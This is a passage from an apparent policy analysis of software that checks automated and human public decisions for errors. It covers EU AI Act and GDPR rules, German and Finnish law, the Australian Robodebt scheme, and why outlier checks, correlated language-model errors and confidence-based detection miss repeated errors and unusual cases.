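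The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption narrowly. The official must have completed every step of the assessment before the program runs. The program may then compare the decision with earlier ones, but it may not work out criteria from those decisions and propose a new assessment. Human review must be "meaningful and comprehensive" and cover the material behind the first decision as well as the program's output. The reviewer needs information about the discrepancy, not just a flag.

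This seems compatible with blind reassessment if the office shows the reviewer the reason for the flag afterwards. A review in which the reviewer never sees that reason might not qualify.

The choice of method may matter too. A list of the 20 nearest past claims and their outcomes is plainly a comparison. A conditional model learns from past decisions which facts count, and a notice that a refusal had a 4 per cent probability comes close to proposing an approval. If a European court adopted the warnings used in Jiangsu's courts, they would fail the legal test more clearly, because the program itself predicts a sentence.

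The Commission gives the example of a program that analyses eligibility checks public officials have already completed. The program looks for deviations to support quality assurance and reporting, but does not propose outcomes in live cases or rate staff. Officials or a quality control unit then decide whether a deviation matters.

### Profiling

A system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling.

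A system may profile the staff who make the decisions. The Commission describes a program that looks for deviations in hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The first function could qualify for the exemption, but the second rules it out. A European agency that copied the American focused reviews and used software to pick out unusual judges would also risk losing the exemption, because it would be evaluating individual performance. The boundary is not very clear, since the teacher in the recital is also an individual with a personal grading pattern. An office would be safer scoring decisions without attaching the scores to named officials.

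Whether a benefit check profiles claimants is a harder question, because the check has to process their income, rent and health. The Commission considers that its own example involves no profiling, presumably because the program compares decisions and does not evaluate the people concerned. That would be harder to argue for a model that predicts whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit.

### Who decides whether a check is exempt?

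The provider, which can be the office itself if it built the program, first decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons before putting the system into use and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the documentation, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

The exemption also covers only systems that are high-risk because of Annex III. Products such as medical devices are high-risk under a different rule, so a hospital program that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment could not use the exemption.

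These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, partly because technical standards were late. Only one of the standards had been published by October 2026, when the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), was updated. Systems already in use when the rules start are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

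The guidelines are also late. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When software made the decision

Article 6(3)(c) refers to a completed human assessment. If software refused the claim, no human assessment was completed, so the exemption probably does not apply.

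The exception seems to require a completed human assessment. The text refers to "the" previously completed human assessment, which assumes that there is one, and the recital bases the lower risk on that earlier human work. The Commission also makes a completed human assessment the first requirement and wants exceptions to the Act read narrowly. A provider could argue that where no human assessment exists, the program meets the condition because it can't replace or influence one without proper review, but this argument looks weak given the wording and the Commission's reading.

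The other three conditions offer little help:

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Why a check on automated decisions would struggle to meet it |
|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | The Commission excludes systems that score or rank material for an assessment, and a deviation score does this. |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | There was no human activity, and the improvement may not change anyone's legal or economic position. |
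| (d) A preparatory task | The program may supply general information, such as the relevant law, but not an evaluation of the particular case. |

If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system, and an exemption for one part no longer applies. An office therefore cannot avoid the problem by treating the deciding program and the checking program as separate systems.

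But the Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. The European Commission notes in the general part of its guidelines that not all automated decision-making meets this definition. Much benefit software just applies fixed rules that people wrote, so it could refuse 100,000 claims without coming under the Act, while a trained model used to find that software's mistakes could be high-risk. A simple count of outcomes among the nearest past cases might fall outside the definition, but a trained conditional model is very unlikely to.

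A provider might also argue that Annex III does not cover a program that only sends files to staff, because such a program does not evaluate eligibility. This argument is more plausible for a program that produces monthly statistics than for one that selects individual refusals for reassessment.

High-risk systems are legal, but the provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Certain organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft form for this assessment until 15 January 2027. There is a danger that these duties will deter an office from checking its software. The final guidelines could reduce that danger by explaining how the Act treats checks on automated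 decisions.

### The right to a human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has legal effects and also affects them significantly.

Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A public benefit office will normally rely on the third, for which Article 22 requires only that the authorising law contain "suitable measures" to protect people. But in a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the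 Court of Justice held that those measures must include the same three rights. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

The right to human intervention belongs to each person, so an office cannot satisfy it by having people work elsewhere in its process. In the invented office, the program flags 4,140 of 100,000 decisions, and staff might audit another 1,000 at random. The remaining 94,860 decisions, about 95 per cent, are still solely automated. The office needs a law that authorises them, and everyone affected must be able to reach a person. Someone whose refusal had a deviation score of 0.05 has the same right to human intervention as someone whose refusal scored 0.95.

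If a member of staff decides a flagged case afresh before the decision goes out, the decision is no longer solely automated. If staff reassess it later, the claimant first receives an automated decision and then a human correction. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Staff who approve whatever the software decided do not meet that standard.

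In the SCHUFA case, the Court held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to make a loan. By the same reasoning, a reassessment would probably still count as automated if staff simply followed the deviation score.

The right to human intervention complements the check, because people can use it to get a human to review wrong refusals that the program failed to flag. But it depends on people using it, so it misses much the same cases as an appeal system.

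In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal kept the same three grounds.

### Random selection in Germany, limits in Finland

The laws that authorise automated decisions differ widely. German tax law allows software to assess almost any ordinary return but requires officials to examine some cases. Finnish law restricts the kinds of matter that software may decide.

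Section 155(4) of the German Fiscal Code lets tax offices issue assessments entirely by software unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Section 88(5) lets them use automated risk management to decide which cases need further investigation, and it sets minimum requirements for these systems. Officials must examine the cases the system flags. The system must also select a sufficient number of cases at random for full examination by officials, and officials must be able to choose further cases themselves. The tax authorities must regularly review whether the system meets its aims.

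The Code combines targeted review with a random audit, but it does not define how many cases are sufficient for the audit. The law also forbids publishing details of the system if doing so could endanger equal and lawful taxation. Secrecy makes it harder for people to tailor their returns to avoid selection, but it can also prevent outsiders from judging whether the random sample is large enough.

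Taxpayers can also ask in advance for an official to handle their case. If a return could lead to a fully automated assessment, the form must have a field where the taxpayer can explain why an official should handle the case. Filling in this field counts as a reason to take the case out of the automated process.

These safeguards are specific to tax. The German rule for social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, also allows full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the case. It requires the authority to consider important facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would otherwise miss, but it does not require an audit of randomly selected cases.

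Finland added general rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. Under section 53e, an authority may automate a decision only if nothing in the matter requires case-by-case judgment, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The authority has to determine this in advance. The software must follow processing rules that the authority has drawn up from the applicable law. This requirement seems to exclude a model that learns its own criteria from past decisions.

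Software could, for example, calculate a housing supplement from rent, income and household size. If the claimant applied late and says illness was the reason, an official would have to judge the excuse before the software could calculate the payment. A person who receives an automated decision must also be able to request a free review, unless the decision gave them what they asked for.

| | German tax law | Finnish administrative law |
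|---|---|---|
| What software may decide | Tax assessments, unless something calls for an official | Matters that need no case-by-case judgment, or in which an official has supplied it |
| Random selection for officials | Required | Not part of the conditions in section 53e |
| How the person affected can involve an official | By filling in a field in the return | By requesting a free review |
| Main weakness | The law does not define a sufficient sample | The authority may misjudge which matters need judgment |

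The German design suits an outlier check better because a deviation score could be one of several ways to select cases. The risk systems currently select mainly returns that need investigation, rather than assessments that depart from earlier ones.

Under the Finnish design, software that applies fixed rules correctly gives the same result to claims with the same relevant facts. A high deviation score would then usually mean that someone entered a fact wrongly, that the rules had changed, or that the comparison left out a relevant fact, such as savings. Comparison with past cases might be more useful before an authority automates anything. If staff granted 70 per cent of a group of claims with practically identical recorded facts and refused the rest, either some decisions were wrong or staff were judging something that the form does not record. Claims that need such judgment do not belong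 in the automated group.

Germany has a similar limit outside tax and social benefits. Its general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion.

### Advice in the United States

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) cannot order agencies to follow its 2021 recommendation on quality assurance, and a claimant cannot win a case merely by showing that an agency ignored it.

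Binding duties come from the laws on particular programmes, and they can be narrower than the advice. For instance, the Social Security Act requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the disability awards that state offices make on applications for disability insurance. As far as feasible, the agency must choose the awards most likely to be wrong. People make these decisions, but software can support this kind of targeted check. The law sets no matching quota for refusals, so an agency that did only what this law requires would leave wrongful refusals to the appeal system.

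## Why do repeated errors pass the check?

If past decisions share an error, a new decision that repeats it gets a low deviation score, and a correct decision in the same kind of case gets a high one. A repeated error can affect many people. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used one unlawful formula to raise debts against hundreds of thousands of people on welfare.

### How a shared error scores

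Suppose the software in the invented benefit office refuses a claim that the law requires it to grant. Of the 20 nearest past claims, the office wrongly refused 18 for the same reason and granted 2. Only those 2 differ from the new refusal, so its score is 2/20 = 0.10, or 0.14 with smoothing, and no one reviews it. If a member of staff had granted the claim instead, 18 of the 20 would differ, so the check would give the correct decision a score of 0.90 and flag it.

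A reviewer who decides that flagged case blind will probably grant it again. The office should then ask why it refused 18 similar claims, since a flag on a correct decision may be the first sign that the similar cases share an error. A reviewer who knows from the start that the office refused 90 per cent of similar claims may refuse this one too, and the check will have led the office to replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

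A new fault stands out for a while. Suppose the office compares each claim with those of the past 24 months, and has always granted a certain kind of claim. Then a software update causes the system to refuse every claim of that kind.

| Months since the update | Score of a wrong refusal | Score of a correct grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
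| 24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the program flags the wrong refusals for just under five months and then stops. The scores stay high if staff correct the refusals promptly and enter the corrected outcomes in the archive. If staff fall behind, wrong refusals become the usual outcome in the archive, and the program will flag correct grants if the developers repair the fault after 20 months.

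### How Robodebt produced debts

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an Australian investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the method. The Department of Human Services took a person's income for the tax year, as reported to the tax office, and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. If this average was higher than the income the person had declared for a fortnight, the department asked them to explain the difference. It demanded repayment from anyone who could not disprove it.

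Australian law bases the benefit on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Imagine a student who has no earnings from July to December and claims benefit, then works from January to June for $1,000 a fortnight. Her income for the tax year is $13,000, which averages $500 over 26 fortnights. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100. The system would calculate

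debt = 13 × 0.50 × ($500 − $100) = $2,600

She declared her income correctly and owes nothing. Students were especially exposed to this error because the tax and academic years do not coincide, as an expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of how the work changed. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain an overpayment and asking employers for details where necessary. From September 2016, an online system sent 20,000 letters a week and raised debts with as little human involvement as possible. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based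 on averaging.

The formula treated people with the same recorded figures alike, so an outlier check would have given most of these debts low scores. It might have caught some other faults, such as earnings counted twice because the system failed to match an employer's name. Comparing the debts with older human decisions would have been a better test, but not a very good one. Staff had picked those files because an overpayment was likely, so debts were probably common among them. The annual income figure also didn't show when the person had earned the money, which was the most important fact.

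### How the fault came to light

In late 2014, before the scheme began, the welfare policy department's own lawyers advised it that averaging might not be consistent with the law. By the end of 2016, newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and some people had first heard of theirs from a debt collector.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, began setting debts aside, ruling that an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the department did not appeal, and that an appeal would have made the rulings public. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted to never reading a significant 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

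Two Federal Court cases ended the practice of raising debts from averaged tax data alone. In the first, the department used other evidence to recalculate a woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. But it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who concluded in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government settled the second case, and the court declared that the averaged data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts this way.

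The Australian government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The royal commission found that the Robodebt scheme broke the law's rules for calculating income and often produced inaccurate results. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The number of wrong debts remains unknown. The refunds covered every debt based even partly on income averaging, and some people did owe money.

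### When the law changes

Past decisions can also mislead the check after the law changes, even if they were correct when made. Suppose parliament raises the savings limit for a benefit from $10,000 to $15,000. A claimant with $12,000 is now entitled, but the office refused 18 of the 20 nearest past claims under the old limit. Updated software grants the claim, which scores 0.90, while software that still applies the old limit refuses it, which scores only 0.10. An office that sees no burst of flags after such a change should find out whether the developers have updated the software.

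For software with fixed rules, the best remedy is to run the old claims through the new rules and compare new decisions with the recalculated outcomes. Someone has to check the new rules independently first, or the recalculated outcomes will contain the same mistakes as the new decisions. Where people used judgment, the office can't recalculate the outcomes this way. It can drop the older cases, but then it may have few comparable cases for a year or two.

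Practice can change without any new law. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, a study of kidney allocation, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision that was good given the best information ten years ago may not be good today. Some of the rules their program learned apply only to kidneys recovered after 2019.

### A checker that learned from the decider

A conditional model trained on the software's own decisions learns to predict what the software will decide. If the software refuses every claim without a rent contract, the model might put the probability of such a refusal at 99 per cent, and the refusal scores 0.01 whether or not the law requires a contract. A more accurate model would miss more of these errors, and one that predicted the software perfectly would never flag anything, so an office should not judge its checking program by how well it predicts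 past decisions.

Software testing has the same problem. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, describes a builder who misunderstands the specification and then writes both the program and its tests. The tests pass because they contain the same misunderstanding. Having a second agent write the tests helps less if that agent first reads the builder's code or reasoning. The paper also points out that even when the builder fully understands the specification, the tests cover only the behaviour the builder had in mind, so a later change can break something else without any test failing.

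In a benefit office, the team that wrote the rules should not write the test cases. Someone else should work out the right answers from the statute without seeing the code or the team's notes.

### Do two models make the same mistakes?

An office might instead have a second language model check the first. This works only to the extent that the two make different mistakes, and several recent studies find that language models often make the same ones.

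Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, as did more accurate models from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An office that used a strong model to check a weaker one would probably underestimate the weaker model's error rate.

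A checking model also has to be accurate about the law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. The best answered 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and the worst 57.7 per cent. On written-answer questions, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Two models with error rates like these will sometimes both be wrong on the same question, even if their errors are unrelated.

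Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of k models is roughly

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time.

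Choosing models from different companies seems to help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, and calculated how often both accept the same false claim:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, 1 per cent of false claims are accepted by both. If ρ is 0.3, the share accepted by both rises to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7 per cent.

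One comparison used the models' internal states instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims. With another way of reading the internal states, shared errors rose slightly. A less similar partner may also be less accurate, which cancels the benefit.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that works without known correct answers. The office separately asks both models whether a statement and its opposite are true, for example that a claimant's savings are above the limit and that they are not. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, their answers look consistent and the test misses the error, so it gives only a minimum number of shared errors.

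These studies may overstate the problem somewhat. If the answer key is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong for the same correct answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists faulty questions among the possible reasons for shared errors. Similarly, the human coders may have been wrong on some of the questions where Yorke's eight configurations agreed with one another but not with the coders.

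Changing the method of checking may catch more errors than changing the model. *Theoria* (2026) compared a structured checker of reasoning with two checkers that judged answers as a whole. At least one checker erred on 15 problems, but all three erred on only 2 of them. The sample is small, and someone still has to decide which checker is right when they disagree. For a benefit office, this result supports combining a comparison with past cases and a separate check against the written rules.

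### Comparing with something other than past decisions

An office could instead compare new decisions with a better standard than its own past decisions. Outcomes are the best standard where they exist. For Robodebt, an auditor could have drawn 1,000 debts at random, obtained payslips or bank statements, and recalculated each debt from actual fortnightly earnings. Many benefit decisions have no such outcome to check. For example, an auditor can't later confirm from a record like a payslip whether a person with chronic pain was unable to work.

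Fresh decisions by experts are the next best standard, and an office can use them as the comparable cases, but they are expensive. The experts must work from the law, because if they all follow the same internal manual, they may repeat its mistakes.

Appeal rulings come with legal reasons, but there are too few of them to change a deviation score. External tribunals corrected 0.05 per cent of robodebts, according to a chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Automated States*. That is one in 2,000, so a set of 20 comparable cases would rarely include a corrected one, and a single corrected case would move the score by only 0.05. An office should treat a ruling as a test of the rule behind the decision and look for every other case the rule affected. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important rulings and setting up systems to bring significant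 tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention.

### Auditing rules instead of cases

When one rule produces thousands of decisions, it is quicker to examine the rule than to compare the decisions. An auditor who ran the imaginary student through Robodebt's formula would have got a debt of $2,600, when the student legally owed nothing. That one test would have shown that the formula was unsound, however many of its debts were consistent with one another.

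The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined Robodebt's rules and reported in April 2017 that they accurately captured the requirements of the law. The department had a good deal of input into that report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The royal commission recommended making the rules and algorithms of automated systems available to independent experts, and considering a public body with power to audit them.

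Human decisions seldom come with a list of rules, but a program can extract one from them. Pollack and colleagues did this for decisions about kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys that surgeons recover are never transplanted. The usual procedure offers each kidney to patients in a fixed order, and the organ deteriorates while they or their doctors turn it down. Allocating it out of sequence is faster but passes over people higher on the list.

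The program learned from the results of past offers for 100,674 kidneys. It estimated the probability that someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, and recommended leaving the sequence if that probability was below two-thirds. It made a recommendation only if the whole margin of error lay on one side of the two-thirds threshold. On 21,574 other kidneys, it could settle 93.5 per cent of cases with 113 readable rules.

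The researchers then asked an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 to compare the 113 rules with medical research.

| Result of the trial audit | Rules |
|---|---|
| Keep the rule for now | 62 |
| Refer to physicians | 43 |
| Consider the opposite action | 8 |

All eight rules in the last group send kidneys out of sequence, and the agent suggested keeping them in sequence. Six of the eight concern high creatinine, a sign that the donor's kidneys may have been injured recently. Doctors have often turned such kidneys down, but newer studies suggest that the injury need not shorten the life of the transplant if the kidney is otherwise good. An outlier check would not flag these refusals, because they are common, but the audit could, because it used evidence from outside the archive. The audit also required reading only 113 rules instead of thousands of files.

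The study does not show that the agent was right about any of the rules. The agent chose the research papers and devised its own criteria, the researchers' instructions encouraged it to be permissive about keeping or reversing rules, and no physician validated the results. The 62 retained rules are especially weak evidence, because the agent judged most rules in groups and generally kept any that left a kidney in the sequence. For the two reversals that did not concern creatinine, the agent objected that existing studies covered only lower-quality kidneys, which is a reason to doubt a rule but hardly enough to justify reversing it.

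The program also predicts whether someone will accept a kidney, not whether the transplant will succeed. Even if doctors are wrong to refuse a certain kind of kidney, keeping those kidneys in the sequence will save them only if doctors start accepting them. Otherwise the new rule could waste more kidneys than the old one.

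## Why do unusual cases pass the check?

An unusual case passes the check because the record doesn't show what is unusual about it, or because the program compares it with cases that are not really comparable. This differs from a repeated error, which passes because the comparable cases contain it too. A better formula can help when the archive holds few similar cases, but not when nobody recorded the decisive fact or the form made an odd case look standard.

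### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, gave the standard example of a missing fact in a 1954 book comparing statistical prediction with clinicians' judgment. Suppose a formula predicts from a few recorded traits that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning will ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs, even though it may be excellent for professors in general.

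The right decision on a benefit claim can also depend on a rare fact that isn't in the file. Suppose the invented office refuses claimants who miss a compulsory interview without a good reason. Two claimants of the same age, with the same rent and earnings, each miss one, and the file gives no reason for either. One forgot, and the other was unconscious in hospital. The office refused 19 of the 20 nearest past claims, so both refusals get a deviation score of 1/20 = 0.05, although only the first is right.

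No other formula would separate them. Whatever the method, the program calculates

deviation score = g(x, y)

where x is the list of recorded facts, y is the decision, and g is the formula together with the archive. If two claims have the same x and the same y, they get the same score. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either. If 300 refusals a year have this record and 9 of the claimants were in hospital, the program can flag all 300 or none of them, and flagging them all gives a precision of 3 per cent. The reviewers would then have to telephone the claimants, because the file tells them no more than it told the program.

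The office can add a question about hospital stays, but the next claimant may have been at a funeral or looking for a missing child. Each reason is rare, and nobody can list them all in advance. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, point out that a judge who learns something unexpected about a defendant can take it into account, while most data-driven rules have fixed inputs and can't use a fact that was absent from their training data.

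A missing fact can also make a correct decision look wrong. In the Canadian refugee cases, where people made the decisions, much depends on whether the decision-maker believes the claimant's account. So two people from the same country who fear persecution on the same ground may rightly get different results. Barale and colleagues argue that such a disparity is unfair only if no legally relevant difference explains it. A program given only the country and the ground can't determine whether such a difference exists.

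### Few true comparables

The woman who lives on a boat has a different problem. Even if the office has recorded everything relevant about her (the boat, the wages in food and fuel, the brother abroad), the archive contains hardly anyone like her.

A nearest-neighbour program set to find 20 claims always finds 20, however far away they are. For an ordinary claim, the 20th neighbour might be at a distance of 0.4. For hers it is at 3.8, and most of the 20 claimants resemble her only in having no rent contract. The office refused 17 of the 20. If the software refuses her too, the score is 3/20 = 0.15, and nobody reviews the decision. The score would be the same if all 20 neighbours had been nearly identical to her, because the formula uses only the outcomes, not the distances.

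Recording more about each claimant makes close matches rarer. Suppose the archive holds 100,000 claims. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 combinations, so each combination has about 98 past claims on average. Twenty facts allow more than a million combinations, so most have none. Cen and Raghavan describe the same trade-off in medicine. A program that compares patients by age, height and weight finds many matches. If it also uses their height and weight in every earlier year of life, it describes each patient better but has fewer similar patients to learn from.

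### A standard category for a non-standard case

Suppose instead that the online form has a compulsory question about housing with three answers: tenant, owner, or living with family or friends. The woman pays $400 a month for her mooring, but there is nowhere to enter it. The form won't let her continue without an answer, so she picks "living with family or friends", and the software pays her no housing supplement.

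Her record now looks ordinary, because thousands of past claimants also lived with family or friends and paid no rent. If 98 of the 100 nearest got no supplement, the decision scores 2/100 = 0.02, and her 20th-nearest neighbour is as close as anyone else's. A program that looks for isolated cases will not find her, because the form did not record what made her case unusual.

Unlike in the hospital case, the claimant knew the decisive fact and would have told the office. Blind reassessment doesn't recover that fact if the reviewer works from the same form. A program that extracts facts from letters can also miss a decisive fact. If it records only a fixed set of features from each letter, as the Chinese theft experiment did with nine yes-or-no facts, it leaves out everything else, and the reviewer needs the original letter to notice.

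An audit can overlook these errors for the same reason. Auditors who reread the stored record will agree with the software and report a low error rate. The office could have them telephone a few hundred randomly chosen claimants and ask what the form left out. This takes longer than reading a file, but it lets the office estimate how often an incomplete record leads to a wrong decision.

### Measuring how far away the neighbours are

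For cases with few true comparables there are technical remedies. The simplest is to measure the isolation directly. The program calculates

u(x) = d(x, x₍ₖ₎)

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest past case and d is the distance. It does the same for every case in the archive, which shows how large the distance normally is. If 99 per cent of past claims have their 20th neighbour within 1.5, a claim whose 20th neighbour is at 3.8 is unusual, and the office can send it to a person whatever the software decided. With 100,000 claims a year, this rule would select about 1,000.

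The office has to treat this distance separately from the deviation score. The program of Valko and colleagues plays down isolated cases, which makes sense for finding outlier decisions. But an office that wants to protect people in unusual circumstances should treat a lack of comparable cases as a reason for review in itself.

Measuring a claim's distance from its neighbours can miss unusual claims and flag ordinary ones. If 30 people live on boats and the office wrongly refused them all, each claim has 20 close neighbours with the same error, so none looks isolated. Claimants in a remote district, meanwhile, might differ widely in rent and travel costs, so the program would send many of their claims to staff even if the software decides them well. Comparing each claim's distance with those of its neighbours reduces this second problem, but it also makes boat claims look more normal when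 their neighbours are isolated too.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Statistical models need a similar safeguard, because they give an answer for any input in the right format. Researchers call an input "out-of-distribution" if it comes from a source unlike the training data, and they have developed many methods for detecting such inputs. Most of these methods use either the internal features or the confidence of a model trained to classify familiar inputs.

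*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither feature-based nor confidence-based methods test whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Feature-based methods test whether the input lies far from the training inputs in the model's internal representation, while confidence-based methods test whether the model is uncertain which of its known classes to choose. A model trained to tell cats from dogs cannot answer "neither", and it may confidently label an aeroplane a cat because of some feature that separates cats from dogs.

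An unusual case can pass the check when the model's features don't distinguish it from familiar cases. In one experiment, researchers trained an image model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. A randomly chosen dog picture scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar picture 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its features for dogs resembled those for cats.

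Irrelevant features also make unusual cases harder to detect. In a larger test with four models, keeping only the features most useful for spotting a particular set of strange images improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those features required seeing the strange images first, and for one model, features chosen for one set made detection worse on others.

Using a model's confidence to detect unfamiliar cases worked no better. When Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images also passed, on average across 14 models. They also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and was 96.3 per cent accurate on familiar kinds of material. At the same threshold, more than nine in ten items from two other collections passed as familiar. The opposite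 mistake occurred with familiar photographs that contained several objects. The models were unsure about these because more than one label was correct.

Mashaw's marginal claimant is the benefit office's equivalent of the crowded photograph. A confidence threshold would send his claim to staff, but the system might be highly confident in refusing the woman on the boat.

Several popular fixes had limited success. Combining the two kinds of score helped on some data and not on others. Averaging over many possible models, a standard way to represent a lack of knowledge, became less useful for detection as the amount of familiar data grew. Training a model to give less confident predictions on strange examples improved detection on most tests but reduced accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by more than 10 per cent. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when the strange examples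 in training resembled those that turned up later. In one difficult comparison, even the largest model tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, produced features for some unfamiliar images that were indistinguishable from those of familiar ones. This caused an error of more than 5 per cent that no detection method could remove.

These experiments used images and sentences and examined the Mahalanobis distance on features that a network had learned, so they are not direct evidence about the distance to the k-th neighbour on a list of recorded facts. Still, they suggest using two distances. A distance learned from past outcomes gives little weight to facts that seldom affected a decision, and living on a boat seldom did because almost nobody lives on one. The office could score decisions with the learned distance and look for unusual cases with a simpler one that includes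 every legally relevant fact.

### Conformal prediction and abstention

Conformal prediction is a way of turning a score into a set of plausible answers with a known error rate. The office sets aside some past claims whose right outcomes it has established, for example through a random audit, and calculates the deviation score of each right outcome. Suppose there are 999 such claims and the office accepts an error rate of 5 per cent. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position

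(999 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 950

as the cut-off. If that score is 0.80, the program keeps every outcome of a new claim that scores 0.80 or less. When one outcome survives, the answer is clear. When both survive, the program abstains, meaning that it leaves the claim to a person.

For a claim whose neighbours split evenly, granting and refusing both score 0.50, so the program keeps both answers and a person decides. For the woman on the boat, refusing scores 0.15 and granting scores 0.85, so the program keeps only the refusal and doesn't send her claim to a person. Conformal prediction uses whatever score the office gives it, and this score doesn't measure how far her claim is from its neighbours.

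The method does come with a mathematical guarantee. The right outcome will be in the set at least 95 per cent of the time, provided that the new claims come from the same source as the 999. But this is an average over all claims. Suppose 1 per cent of claims are unusual, and the set contains the right outcome for 95.5 per cent of ordinary claims but only 45.5 per cent of unusual ones:

0.99 × 95.5 + 0.01 × 45.5 = 95.0 per cent

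The guarantee holds even though the method fails more than half of the people in unusual circumstances. The office can calculate a separate cut-off for each group, but only if the group has enough audited claims, and these cases are unusual because there are few similar claims. If the office uses its own past decisions instead of audited outcomes, the guarantee covers only what the office would have decided, including any shared errors.

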